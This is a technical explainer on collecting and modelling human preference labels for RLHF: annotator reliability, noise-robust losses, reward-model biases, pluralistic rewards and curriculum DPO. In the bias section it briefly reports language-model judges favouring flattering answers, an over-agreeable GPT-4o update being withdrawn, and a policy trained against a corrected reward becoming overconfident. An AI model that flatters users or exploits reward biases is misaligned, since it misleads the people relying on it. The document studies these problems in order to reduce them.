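An annotator's choice may change from one occasion to the next, but they choose the response with the higher underlying reward more often. Bradley–Terry is this model with one particular distribution of $\varepsilon$. If someone picks the warm reply 75% of the time, a reward model can learn that they weakly prefer it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reasoning for weak preferences.

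Patterns across many choices can be very stable. In *LLMAdBench* (2026), people compared ways of placing advertisements in chatbot responses. The researchers repeatedly split the data into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The split-half reliability, where 1 is perfect, was 0.975 when the advertisements carried a label and 0.966 when they didn't. In *JudgmentBench* (2026), annotators chose the higher-quality output 66.9% of the time, and this figure stayed between 66.1% and 67.5% when any one annotator was left out.

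But a shared bias is stable too, so it matters whether the unsettled choices are random or lean in one direction. Random guesses only weaken the signal. If 80% of people with a preference choose the warm reply, and 30% of all labels are guesses, the warm reply still wins, but 71% of the time instead of 80%. Choices that depend on wording or on the order of the responses can make the wrong response win.

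Ghafouri and colleagues offer some evidence that inconsistency is linked to lower harm ratings. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points lower on average, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. However, the rating scale could produce part of this link. An annotator who rates every request 100 is perfectly consistent and as strict as possible, while one who answers at random will average about 50. The less consistent group could therefore look lenient without having more permissive views. The researchers also say nobody yet knows whether filtering out inconsistent annotators would improve a reward model.

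### Instructions, training and interfaces

Controlled tests of how clearer instructions affect preference labels seem to be rare, but some studies with detailed rules report high agreement. In *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (2026), three annotators compared 100 pairs using a four-dimension protocol. All three agreed on 70, and kappa between any two annotators ranged from 0.67 to 0.77. In *Understanding Learner-LLM Chatbot Interactions and the Impact of Prompting Guidelines* (2025), annotators checked whether people had followed different kinds of advice on writing prompts. Kappa was 0.853 for specific rules written for the task and 0.703 for guidelines written by GPT.

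In both cases, the rules also changed what the annotators were judging and made it more objective. An instruction to always choose the shorter response would produce nearly perfect agreement but very poor labels. Instructions can also shift everyone's choices in the same direction, as InstructGPT's did by rewarding hedging. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) found in an experiment that changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed their preferences about its behaviour. Even background information about the model can therefore affect the labels.

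It is hard to tell whether training makes annotators more reliable, because there is often no correct answer to test them against. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave 209 pairs to in-house annotators who had been through several rounds of training and to external annotators from the general public. The groups agreed on 70% of pairs and chose opposite winners on only 4.5%. In the remaining cases, one group called a tie, so training seems to have mostly affected whether people treated a small difference as a tie. On 85 pairs, selected mainly because the groups disagreed, GPT-4 matched the trained annotators 64% of the time and the external ones 44%. This suggests that training makes a difference, but GPT-4's agreement doesn't prove that the trained group was right.

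A better interface can help annotators notice more in the responses they compare. *DxHF* (Shi, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) uses GPT-4 to split each response into short claims, each containing one piece of information. The interface shows the claims beside the original text, fades those that seem less relevant to the conversation, and draws lines between similar claims in the two responses. Annotators can then see what one response includes and the other leaves out.

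The researchers tested this with 160 people, who each judged five pairs with the new interface and five with an ordinary one. Accuracy rose from 61.6% to 66.3%, and each judgement took 18 seconds longer on average. Among the 138 people who expressed some uncertainty, the gain was 6.4 percentage points.

By the square rule used earlier to compare AI labels with human ones, one label at 66.3% accuracy is about as useful as two at 61.6%. Spending the extra 18 seconds on a label would then be more efficient than collecting a second one whenever an ordinary judgement takes longer than about 18 seconds. This estimate is rough, because the experiment used only ten pairs and measured accuracy against existing labels from Anthropic's dialogue data, which also contain errors. The fading could also steer people towards whatever a language model rates as relevant.

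Shi and colleagues say the interface is unsuitable for judging tone, style or coherence. Reducing the replies to the panicking presenter to a list of claims would show which reply suggests a quick run-through, but would lose most of their warmth.

### Test questions and pay

Developers can catch careless annotators by mixing in questions with known answers. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) compared two ways of doing this with 90 online workers. Each worker picked the safer response in nine pairs, two of which were tests. For half of the workers, the test pairs looked like the others, but had answers to which a reward model assigned a probability close to 1. The other half saw the same test pairs with an added instruction to pick a particular response.

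| Type of test question | Accuracy on other questions, workers who passed | Accuracy on other questions, workers who failed |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden among ordinary pairs | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| With an explicit instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The hidden questions separated good workers from worse ones more clearly, presumably because people couldn't save their attention for the obvious tests. But the other questions also had fairly clear answers, and even the workers who failed got most of them right. A developer who removes everyone who fails one question will lose many useful annotators.

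Annotators who pass a test can still be unreliable on other judgements. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were, and gave the maximum score on 46 of 48 checks with identical responses. They were clearly paying attention, but still agreed less about similarity of meaning than about similarity of form. When the answer depends on taste, test questions may also screen out people with unusual preferences.

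A company could instead have experts check a sample of each annotator's work. *How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows why this is inefficient for preferences. In its model, an annotator judges a share $\eta$ of pairs carefully and guesses on the rest. Suppose 70% of careful people, including experts, would choose the same response in a typical pair. A fully careful annotator would then agree with an expert on only 58% of pairs, and one who guesses a fifth of the time would agree on 56.4%. Telling these two annotators apart, with a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other, would take about 10,000 checks.

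Liu, Wang and colleagues also calculated a best case, in which the checker knows exactly what share of people prefer each response. On three of four real datasets, the checker still needed about 100–500 checks per annotator to reach a reasonably reliable verdict. The fourth required far fewer because most of its pairs had a clear winner.

Their alternative is to give annotators some of the same pairs twice without telling them. If careful people give a different answer on the second occasion with probability $\delta/2$, the chance of a consistent answer is

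$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2}$$

With $\delta = 0.1$, a fully careful annotator is consistent 95% of the time, and one who guesses on a fifth of pairs is consistent 86% of the time. About 100 repeated pairs can distinguish the two. This method doesn't require an expert or penalise annotators for unusual tastes.

The number of repeats needed depends heavily on $\delta$, however. If careful people repeat their choices only 68% of the time, as the ten ChatGPT users did, $\delta$ is 0.64. The two annotators would then be consistent on 68% and 64.4% of pairs, and telling them apart would take nearly 1,900 repeats. Annotators can also be perfectly consistent without judging the responses carefully. Reversing the order of the responses will catch someone who always picks the first one, but not someone who always picks the longer one.

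Companies can also pay annotators according to such checks. Liu, Wang and colleagues compare an all-or-nothing bonus with pay that rises steadily with the average score. They measure the company's loss compared with an ideal situation in which it could observe effort directly. With $n$ checks that each provide information $I$, the loss shrinks in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{In\log n}} \;\text{ for the bonus} \qquad\qquad \frac{1}{In} \;\text{ for steady pay}$$

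Ten times as many checks reduce the loss tenfold under steady pay, but typically only three- to fivefold under the bonus. More checks make it easier to predict who will pass, so an annotator can reduce their effort until they are just above the threshold.

This theory assumes that annotators know how much effort pays best, which seems optimistic for someone answering nine questions online. The experiment with hidden test questions offered every worker a bonus worth half the base pay, so it doesn't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful. It does show that such questions can identify better workers.

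### More annotators or more pairs

A developer with money for 9,000 labels could have three people judge each of 3,000 pairs, or one person judge each of 9,000. Under the simple assumptions behind the 73% example, a single label is right 84% of the time and a majority of three 93%. Using the square of the lead over guessing again, the majority label is worth about 1.6 single labels, but it costs three times as much. For training, labelling more pairs once each is the better use of the money, provided that new pairs are cheap to produce. A reward model can average out random errors across similar pairs, and more pairs cover more kinds of prompt.

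Real data on emotions show similar diminishing returns. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (Wen, Zhang and Tan, 2026) used datasets in which several people had labelled the emotion in each line of a conversation, and tested how well some of the labels predicted another person's label. On three datasets, a second extra label improved the prediction by only about a third as much as the first. People may disagree about emotions differently from how they disagree about chatbot responses, but in both cases returns diminish because later labels often repeat what earlier ones have shown.

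If each further vote on a pair helps less than the one before, the best policy is to give the next vote to whichever pair would gain most from it. Wen and colleagues found that assigning extra labels where they were predicted to help most beat an equal split on two datasets, but not on the third, where the gains were hard to predict.

Several labels per pair are more valuable for finding out why people disagree and for evaluation, where mistakes in a small test set can change which model appears better. A developer could collect one label for most training pairs but have three or more people judge a few hundred pairs, then show the same people some of those pairs again several days later with the order within each pair reversed.

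If annotators repeat their own choices but disagree with one another, the cause is probably taste. If they contradict themselves, the responses may be nearly equal, or the annotators may lack a settled preference or be inattentive. Hidden test questions can help rule out inattention. In the example of the panicking presenter, the first result would mean that different users want different replies, and collecting more votes would only measure more precisely how many want each one.

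## Fitting a reward model to noisy or biased labels

Even when a developer collects judgements carefully, some will be wrong, and the reward model has to learn from them anyway. The simplest assumption is that these errors are random, so that each recorded label has a fixed probability $\varepsilon$, the *flip rate*, of being the opposite of the annotator's real preference.

### What random flips do

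Suppose that without errors the warm reply to the panicking presenter would win a share $p$ of the labels. With flips, its share is

$$q = (1-\varepsilon)p + \varepsilon(1-p) = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)p$$

As long as $\varepsilon$ is below 0.5, $q$ is above 0.5 exactly when $p$ is, so the flips don't change which reply wins in the long run, but they make its lead look smaller. If $\varepsilon = 0.16$, the error rate that 73% agreement implied under the simplest assumptions, a reply that would get 90% of the labels without flips gets only 77%. The Bradley–Terry model then gives it a lead of 1.2 points instead of 2.2.

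Large gaps shrink the most. At this flip rate no reply can win more than 84% of the labels, so the fitted gap can't exceed 1.66. A true gap of 0.5 becomes 0.34, and a true gap of 5 becomes 1.62. If every gap shrank by the same factor, a developer could compensate by lowering the penalty weight $\beta$. But the gaps shrink unevenly, so an improvement ten times as large as another counts for only about five times as much in training.

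Flips also make each label less informative. Compared with a clean label, a noisy one is worth

$$\frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,p(1-p)}{q(1-q)}$$

For two replies of nearly equal quality, $p$ and $q$ are both close to 0.5, and a noisy label is worth $0.68^2$, or about 46%, of a clean one. This is the same formula as the earlier rule that a label's worth grows with the square of the labeller's lead over guessing. At $p = 0.9$ the noisy label is worth only 24% of a clean one, because clean labels would nearly all agree and the flips add a lot of variation.

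Experiments are consistent with this. *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (Shen, Sharma and Qin, 2024) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models of 350 million to 7 billion parameters on them. With 30% of labels flipped, 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset kept at least 90% of their best accuracy. The models became much less confident, with predicted probabilities gathering around 50%. The formula also predicts this loss of confidence, since flipping 30% of labels turns a 90% preference into 66%.

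Those percentages make the damage look smaller than it was. Guessing is right half the time, so a model that falls from 70% accuracy to 65% has kept 93% of its accuracy but lost a quarter of its lead over guessing. One exception was a 7-billion-parameter model that kept only 79% of its best accuracy on HH-RLHF, the dialogue data Anthropic released from its 2022 project. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced half of the training labels with arbitrary ones. Accuracy on RewardBench fell from 84.3% to 75.7%, which is also a loss of a quarter of the lead over guessing.

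### Undoing the flips in the loss

A developer who knows the flip rate can change the loss so that, on average, it equals the loss on clean labels. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, worked this out for DPO and showed that it also applies to reward models. Let $\Delta$ be the reward of the truly preferred response minus that of the other, and let $L(\Delta) = -\log\sigma(\Delta)$ be the ordinary loss. The new loss $\hat L$ has to satisfy

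$$(1-\varepsilon)\,\hat L(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\hat L(-\Delta) = L(\Delta)$$

because a flipped label reverses the sign of the gap. Writing the same equation with $-\Delta$ in place of $\Delta$ gives two equations for two unknowns, and the solution is

$$\hat L(\Delta) = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta) - \varepsilon L(-\Delta)}{1-2\varepsilon} = L(\Delta) - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-2\varepsilon}\,\Delta$$

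In training, $\Delta$ is the score of the response the label favours minus the score of the other response. Suppose the warm reply is better and the reward model scores it 1 point higher, so the clean loss is 0.31. With $\varepsilon = 0.16$, the corrected loss is 0.08 when the label is right and 1.55 when it is flipped. Weighting these by 84% and 16% gives an average of 0.31, which equals the clean loss.

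The price is variance. The standard deviation of the corrected loss is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)}}{1-2\varepsilon}\,|\Delta|$$

which is 0.54 in this example, more than the loss itself. At a flip rate of 40% it would be 2.4. The correction removes the bias but can't restore lost information, and Chowdhury and colleagues find that the number of pairs needed grows as $1/(1-2\varepsilon)^2$. That means 2.2 times as many pairs at 16% flips and 25 times as many at 40%.

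On a single pair, the corrected loss also falls without limit as the gap between the two rewards grows. Contradictory labels on similar pairs normally prevent this, but they may not if a large network memorises each label separately. Training would then need to stop early or restrict the size of the rewards.

*Label smoothing* looks almost the same but has a plus sign where the correction has a minus:

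$$(1-\varepsilon)L(\Delta) + \varepsilon L(-\Delta) = L(\Delta) + \varepsilon\Delta$$

Label smoothing discourages large gaps between the rewards of two responses. The labels already understate how strongly people prefer one response to the other, and smoothing shrinks that preference further. For example, a 90% preference recorded as 77% ends up at 68%. Smoothing still preserves the ranking of the responses, and it can prevent overfitting. *GRAM* (2025) reports that smoothing was critical for training its reward models.

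Chowdhury and colleagues compared these losses on 10,000 pairs of film reviews, after flipping 40% of the labels. The goal was to write positive reviews, which a separate classifier scored from 0 to 1:

| Training method | Clean labels | Ordinary loss | Label smoothing | Corrected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.99 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Reward model, then reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.94 |

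Conditions were close to ideal for the correction. The researchers had flipped the labels themselves, so they knew the error rate and knew that the errors were random. They had also removed close pairs beforehand.

When the flip rate $\varepsilon$ is unknown, a developer can use a *symmetric* loss, meaning that $\ell(\Delta) + \ell(-\Delta)$ is a constant $C$. With flipped labels, its average is $(1-2\varepsilon)\ell(\Delta) + \varepsilon C$, which is smallest at the same point as the clean loss for any $\varepsilon$ below 0.5. *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences* (2025) builds on this property. One such loss, $\sigma(-\Delta)$, is smallest at an infinite gap even when the preference is weak, so it can teach a model which response is better but not by how much.

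### Some labels are less reliable than others

A single flip rate implies that annotators are as likely to miss a glaring factual error as to misjudge which of two kind replies is better. Two methods from 2026 drop this assumption. Both use good-or-bad labels on single responses instead of preference pairs.

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) introduced SelectiveRM in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*. The method filters the data during training by comparing each label with the reward model's predictions for responses that have similar embeddings. A "bad" label fits poorly if the response's close neighbours all score well. At each training step, the method uses only a set share of the labels, choosing those that fit best, and ignores the rest. A developer who thinks 20% of the labels are wrong would set the share to 80%.

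The researchers specify the errors they added only by overall rates, so their tests are weak evidence about noise that varies between examples. In a follow-up, *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested such noise more directly. They made the chance of a flip depend on a model's prediction for each response, then estimated two flip rates per response, one for each direction. Noisy labels alone can't identify these rates. If 77% of labels favor a response, the true preference could be 90% with some labels flipped, or 77% with none flipped. CleanRM therefore needs trusted labels for about 5% of the data. It adjusts the estimated rates until the labels they imply resemble the trusted labels on similar responses, then trains the reward model with a loss corrected for those rates.

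The table shows $R^2$, the share of the variation in clean test labels that the reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always predicting the average label.

| Method | HelpSteer (helpfulness) | UltraFeedback (overall quality) | PKU-SafeRLHF (severity of harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| Corrected loss, one flip rate for all | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
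| Filtering with SelectiveRM | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Corrected loss, separate rates for each response | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

Filtering did better than single-rate correction on all three datasets, and correction with separate rates did best. CleanRM had an advantage over SelectiveRM because it used trusted labels, though the best competing method that also used them reached only 0.291 on HelpSteer.

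A trusted label is harder to define when people want different things. One example in *CleanRM* contrasts a response offering practical help with one offering empathy. Pan and colleagues accept that both are appropriate, but suppose that the true preference is for the practical one and treat a vote for empathy as noise. Applied to the panicking presenter, the method would "correct" the labels of everyone who wanted sympathy.

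### What a 39% noise rate means

The SelectiveRM paper also gives estimated noise rates for public datasets. They range from 1.4% for PKU-SafeRLHF and 3.6% for HelpSteer to 39% for HH-RLHF and 48% for SHP, a collection of preferences between Reddit posts. The last two figures would be alarming if they were error rates. But nobody had rechecked the labels. Pan and colleagues used Cleanlab, a program that looks for labels a classifier finds surprising. The usual procedure has three steps:

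1. Split the data into parts, and predict the labels in each part with a classifier trained on the others.
2. For each kind of label, calculate the classifier's average confidence on the examples that carry it.
3. Flag an example if the classifier favours a different label with at least the average confidence for that label.

The noise rate is the number of flagged examples divided by the total. For HH-RLHF, this was 125,334 out of 321,600.

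A flagged label may be an error, but the classifier may also be wrong. In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) trained ten language models on HH-RLHF. Given only the text, all ten scored below 0.74 on a measure where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1. The 321,600 examples seem to be single responses, two from each pair. If so, the classifier had to predict whether a response won without seeing its competitor, and a good response that lost to a better one would look mislabelled.

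The 39% can't be the rate at which labels were randomly flipped. If it were, no reward model could match more than 61% of new labels, but Anthropic's final reward model in the 2022 project matched 74% of choices between the original model's responses.

A low figure doesn't prove that the labels are good either, because Cleanlab can't flag an error that its classifier has learned to predict. If annotators reliably choose the longer response, the classifier will learn to do the same, and Cleanlab will flag the labels that favor the shorter one.

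### What reward models memorise

In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) measured how much a reward model memorises individual preference pairs. They trained a 1-billion-parameter model 25 times on different subsets of two conversation datasets, PRISM and Community, with each pair included 20 times and left out five times. A pair's memorisation score is the average probability that the model gave to the user's choice when the pair was included, minus the average when it was left out. A pair with averages of 0.9 and 0.3 would score 0.6.

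The reward model memorised pairs for which users had expressed a strong preference, although one might hope that it would learn general rules for obvious cases and memorise only the subtle ones. In PRISM, the training loss used the strength of each preference, which could explain this, but the same pattern appeared in Community, where the loss did not use preference strength.

The model also learned patterns that came from how the data was collected. In PRISM, where responses came from 21 chatbots, it associated particular chatbots' styles with winning. In Community, it memorised features of users from a second recruitment wave. A reward model can therefore do well on test pairs from the same chatbots and users but much worse on a new policy's responses. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest excluding some chatbots or groups of users from the training data and using them for testing.

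On unseen pairs, the model relied heavily on simple rules, scoring responses higher if they were longer or complied with the request. It got exceptions to these rules right mainly by memorising them. The most heavily memorised pairs in PRISM included some where the preferred response was a single word.

This is a serious problem for filtering because a label that prefers a short answer to a long one contradicts the model's held-out prediction, just as a mistaken label would. A filter that drops surprising labels will tend to drop these labels too, and the remaining data will support the length rule even more strongly. Before deleting flagged labels, a developer should check whether they favour short answers or refusals more often than the rest, and ask people to judge a sample again. The study measured associations, and its individual scores are imprecise because each pair had only five held-out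 runs, but the check takes little effort.

### Biases that more labels leave in place

Suppose a concise reply to the presenter is 0.5 points better than a padded one, so careful readers would choose it 62% of the time. One group of annotators makes random errors 16% of the time. Another makes no random errors but prefers longer replies, so padding adds 0.9 points to how good a reply seems to them.

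| Annotators | Expected share for the concise reply | 95% range, 1,000 labels | 95% range, 10,000 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 62% | 59–65% | 61–63% |
| Random errors | 58% | 55–61% | 57–59% |
| Drawn to length | 40% | 37–43% | 39–41% |

Collecting ten times as many labels narrows all three ranges, but the last one stays on the wrong side of 50%. The corrected loss would move it further from 50%, because correcting a 40% share for 16% random flips lowers it to 35%.

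Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, measured several biases of this kind in reward models and language-model judges. They used a language model to rewrite responses, strengthening one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, agreement with the user or vagueness) and changing the rest as little as possible. For each feature, three people then judged each of 100 pairs.

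The models contradicted the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Reward models did so more than 50% of the time for jargon and vagueness, both of which can make an answer sound authoritative without making it more useful. They did so only about 15% of the time for lists, since people liked lists too. Language-model judges chose the more flattering response about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it was too agreeable to users.

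Some of these tendencies were visible in the labels used to train the reward models. Annotators had chosen a response 65.5% of the time when only that response used a list, and 54.4% of the time when only that response used jargon. Reward models can turn a slight preference, like the one for jargon, into a much stronger one. In another test, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) added a flattering phrase to the training data as a strong but unreliable sign of the preferred response. The ordinary Bradley–Terry model generally had the lowest accuracy on natural examples, especially when the phrase was common.

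Developers can look for many style biases with simple counts. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) counts characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold markers. If a count predicts the reward much better than it predicts people's choices, the reward model is relying too heavily on that feature.

To reduce the biases, Bharadwaj and colleagues trained the reward models further, adding pairs in which the exaggerated response was labelled as worse. The average difference between how often models and people chose the exaggerated version fell by about half, from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Contradictions with the human majority fell by only about a sixth, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Overall scores on RewardBench stayed about the same.

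Correcting a bias can also create the opposite one. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested reward models whose developers had curated the training data to remove a bias toward long responses. Some of these models scored concise wrong answers above correct ones.

Fixing one bias can replace it with another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter policy against a Skywork reward model and subtracted a penalty from the reward for each token. The responses became shorter, as intended, but the policy also expressed more confidence. Its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell, while its multiple-choice accuracy didn't change. Without the penalty, confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. One possible reason is that caveats add length, so the penalty also discourages the policy from expressing doubt.

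The usual tests would miss this because they evaluate a reward model on a fixed collection of responses, while training leads the policy to write different ones. Two reward models can give the same scores to every response in the collection but different scores to the short, overconfident answers that appear only after training. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no test score on a fixed collection can distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one, even if the tester knows the true rewards. They found that none of 30 published works on such corrections reported enough evidence to show success. They recommend optimising at least two policies against the corrected reward model, then measuring changes in length, confidence and flattery as well as correctness.

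### One score for people who disagree

In the earlier example, a 70–30 split between people who want a warm reply and people who want a brisk one became a reward gap of 0.85. Policy training then exaggerates the majority's preference. With $\beta = 0.1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the warm reply by $e^{8.5}$, or nearly 5,000. If the two replies started out equally likely, the brisk one would almost disappear, even though 30% of people want it.

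A single reward can also overlook a good compromise. Suppose that the two groups would rate three replies as follows, out of 10:

| Reply | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warm | 10 | 0 | 7 |
| Brisk | 0 | 10 | 3 |
| Kind opening, then brisk advice | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The compromise is best on average and far better for the minority, but the majority slightly prefers the warm reply. The warm reply therefore beats each of the others in 70% of comparisons, and a Bradley–Terry model trained on these choices ranks it first.

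A reward model can instead predict a distribution of opinions rather than a single score. It could estimate an average and a spread for each response, or the share of people who would choose it. Developers could use a large spread to identify divided opinion, and the policy could then generate a question about what kind of help the user wants. Training such a model requires several labels per pair, or a record of who gave each label.

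Another option is to train a separate reward model for each group and combine their scores explicitly. In the example, both a weighted average and a rule that maximises the lower of the two scores would select the compromise. This approach needs ratings or strengths of preference, not just choices, and it assumes that a rating of 9 means the same thing in both groups.

Some recent evidence supports looking beyond a single score. Verhoeven and colleagues found that the pairs in PRISM on which the reward model was only moderately successful were typically about disputed political topics, whether or not it had trained on those pairs. We would expect this if the model was averaging opposing views. Compromises may also be common, since participants in the Malaysian study described earlier found 65% of all responses acceptable.

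Measuring separate qualities can also help. When Oprea and Bâra gave their models four extra measurements (length, refusal, toxicity and similarity to the prompt), the best score on HH-RLHF rose to 0.84. These measurements still fed into one reward, so the result shows that they help predict the typical choice, but not that separate rewards would serve a minority better.

Training a separate reward model for each group also divides the data. If 10,000 comparisons come from the two groups in proportion to their size, the minority's model is trained on only 3,000. Under the scaling law described earlier, with 1% of responses relevant to each prompt, this lowers the ceiling on improvement by 12%, from 3.26σ to 2.87σ. That loss may be acceptable to the minority, since the pooled reward would barely reflect their preferences.

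## Choosing the order of the training data

A developer with a set of labelled pairs must choose the order in which to train on them. The default is to shuffle them. A *curriculum* is a deliberately chosen order, usually from easy to hard, as in a school course.

Order can matter even when the pairs are the same, because each training step starts from the model that earlier steps produced, and training stops long before the model has learned everything in the data. Under a common schedule, the step size rises over the first tenth of training and then falls steadily to zero, so the first third of the pairs gets about half of the total step size and the last third gets about 12%. A curriculum that puts the hard pairs last therefore also gives them less influence, so it can beat a random shuffle for reasons that have little to do with learning the basics first.

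### What makes a pair hard

Researchers have measured the difficulty of a preference pair in several ways. The one that takes the least work is the *score gap*, the difference between the ratings that people or a judge model gave the two responses. Pairs with a large gap count as easy. The *reward-model margin* is the same difference, computed from a reward model's scores. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (2024), which trains image generators, ranks several images for each prompt by a reward model's scores and starts with pairs that are far apart in the ranking.

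A third measure is the policy's loss on the pair. In DPO this is useless at the start of training, because the policy is still identical to the reference model (the starting point from which the penalty measures divergence), so every pair has an implied reward gap of zero and a loss of 0.69. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, therefore trained models on half of the data and measured the models' loss on the other half. Finally, a developer can ignore the responses and rate the prompt's difficulty.

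These measures can disagree completely. The numbers below are invented, but each pair is a common type. The first two are replies to the panicking presenter.

| Preferred and rejected response | Score gap | Reward-model margin | Loss of a partly trained policy | Difficulty of the prompt (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm reply over a slightly brisker one | 1 | 3 | 0.6 | 2 |
| Short, practical reply over four paragraphs of sympathy | 4 | −1 | 0.4 | 2 |
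| Correct proof over one with a hidden mistake | 6 | 1 | 1.2 | 9 |

The proof comes first if the pairs are ordered from easy to hard by score gap, but last if they are ordered by loss or prompt difficulty. Ordering by the reward model puts the second pair last, because the model wrongly scores the longer reply higher. Prompt difficulty can't separate the first two pairs. The easy-to-hard order therefore depends on how difficulty is measured.

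### Three stages from four responses

The best-known curriculum for preference data is Curri-DPO, which Pattnaik, Maheshwary and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Enhancing Alignment using Curriculum Learning & Ranked Preferences*. It needs four responses to each prompt, ranked from 1 (best) to 4 (worst), and has three stages:

1. Run DPO on pairs of response 1 and response 4, with the original model as the reference.
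2. Run DPO on pairs of response 1 and response 3, with the model from the first stage as the new reference.
3. Run DPO on pairs of response 1 and response 2, with the model from the second stage as the reference.

The researchers tested this with 5,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 had rated the responses, and 5,000 conversations from OpenAssistant, where people had rated them. They used a different 7-billion-parameter model for each dataset. GPT-4 scored the trained models' answers out of 10 on MT-Bench and compared their answers to the WizardLM questions with the starting model's.

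| Training pairs | UltraFeedback: MT-Bench | UltraFeedback: WizardLM wins | OpenAssistant: MT-Bench | OpenAssistant: WizardLM wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 only | 7.08 | 83.4% | 5.32 | 69.5% |
| 1–2 only | 6.84 | 77.1% | 5.19 | 60.3% |
| All three kinds, shuffled | 6.91 | 74.7% | 5.44 | 65.2% |
| All three, easy to hard in a single run | 7.04 | 73.1% | 5.39 | 66.6% |
| Three stages, original reference | 6.94 | 81.6% | 5.36 | 68.0% |
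| Three stages, renewed reference | 7.43 | 87.1% | 5.71 | 81.8% |

Curri-DPO, in the last row, clearly did best, but most of the gain appeared only when the researchers updated the reference model. The most direct test of order compares the shuffled run with the ordered single run, and there ordering the data helped on two measures and hurt on two.

Renewing the reference model at each stage could help even without a curriculum. As described earlier, the ideal policy multiplies each response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If three stages learned the same rewards and each reached its ideal solution, together they would multiply it by $e^{3r/\beta}$, the same as a single stage with a penalty weight of $\beta/3$. Renewing the reference therefore lets the policy move further from the original model. Showing that the order itself helped would require a run with renewed references and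 randomly filled stages, which the main results don't include. The amount of training may also have differed, since the shuffled run went through its pooled pairs three times while the staged runs seem to have made one pass over each kind.

Curri-DPO also compares difficulty only within a prompt. A 1–4 pair about a hard proof may be harder than a 1–2 pair about a recipe, but Curri-DPO trains on it first. A two-dimensional curriculum addresses this by sorting prompts by complexity and pairs by how easy the responses are to tell apart. With three levels of each, the data fall into a grid of nine cells. Training starts with simple prompts and very different responses, and ends with complex prompts and similar responses. The cells in between have no natural order, so a developer can finish all the simple prompts first, finish all the pairs with very different responses first, or add the two difficulty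 levels together and train on the lowest totals first.

### A fairer comparison on safety training

In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) ran a better-controlled comparison. They started with three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters whose built-in safeguards others had removed, and used DPO to train them to refuse harmful requests.

The labels first needed cleaning. GPT-4o-mini classified 82% of the preferred responses in PKU-SafeRLHF as unsafe, because annotators had only marked which of two responses was safer. In HH-RLHF, 87% of the rejected responses were safe. Keeping only pairs with a safe preferred response and an unsafe rejected one left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs.

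To measure difficulty, the researchers had the untrained model answer each prompt and compared the embedding of its answer with those of the two responses in the pair. A pair was easy if the model's answer was already closer to the safe response. This puts pairs from different prompts on one scale. They then trained each model three times in each of five ways, with the same data and almost the same number of steps. The last column gives the average share of harmful responses on three sets of requests unlike the training data.

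| Order | Stages | Reference | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 1 | Original | 23.5% |
| Fixed, easy to hard | 1 | Original | 19.3% |
| Growing pool | 1 | Original | 13.9% |
| Random within each stage (Curri-DPO) | 3 | Renewed | 19.1% |
| Growing pool within each stage | 3 | Renewed | 9.9% |

The first two rows differ only in the order of the training data, and the easy-to-hard runs had a lower average than the random ones for all nine combinations of model and test set. Some of those differences are small compared with the variation between runs, but the overall result is good evidence that order alone can help.

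The growing pool did much better than a fixed order. At each step, training draws on all pairs up to a certain difficulty, and the limit rises with the square root of time. After a quarter of the steps, half of the pairs are eligible. This changes how often the model sees each pair as well as when. If a pair's difficulty is $d$, from 0 for the easiest to 1 for the hardest, it becomes eligible after a share $d^2$ of the steps. When each batch is an even draw from the eligible pairs, its exposure relative to ordinary shuffling is about

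$$\int_{d^2}^{1} \frac{dt}{\sqrt{t}} = 2(1-d)$$

The easiest pairs appear twice as often as usual, and the hardest tenth of the data appears only a tenth as often. Much of the gain in the one-stage version could therefore come from nearly leaving out the hard pairs. A test of order alone would compare this version with training on the same draws, including repetitions, in shuffled order.

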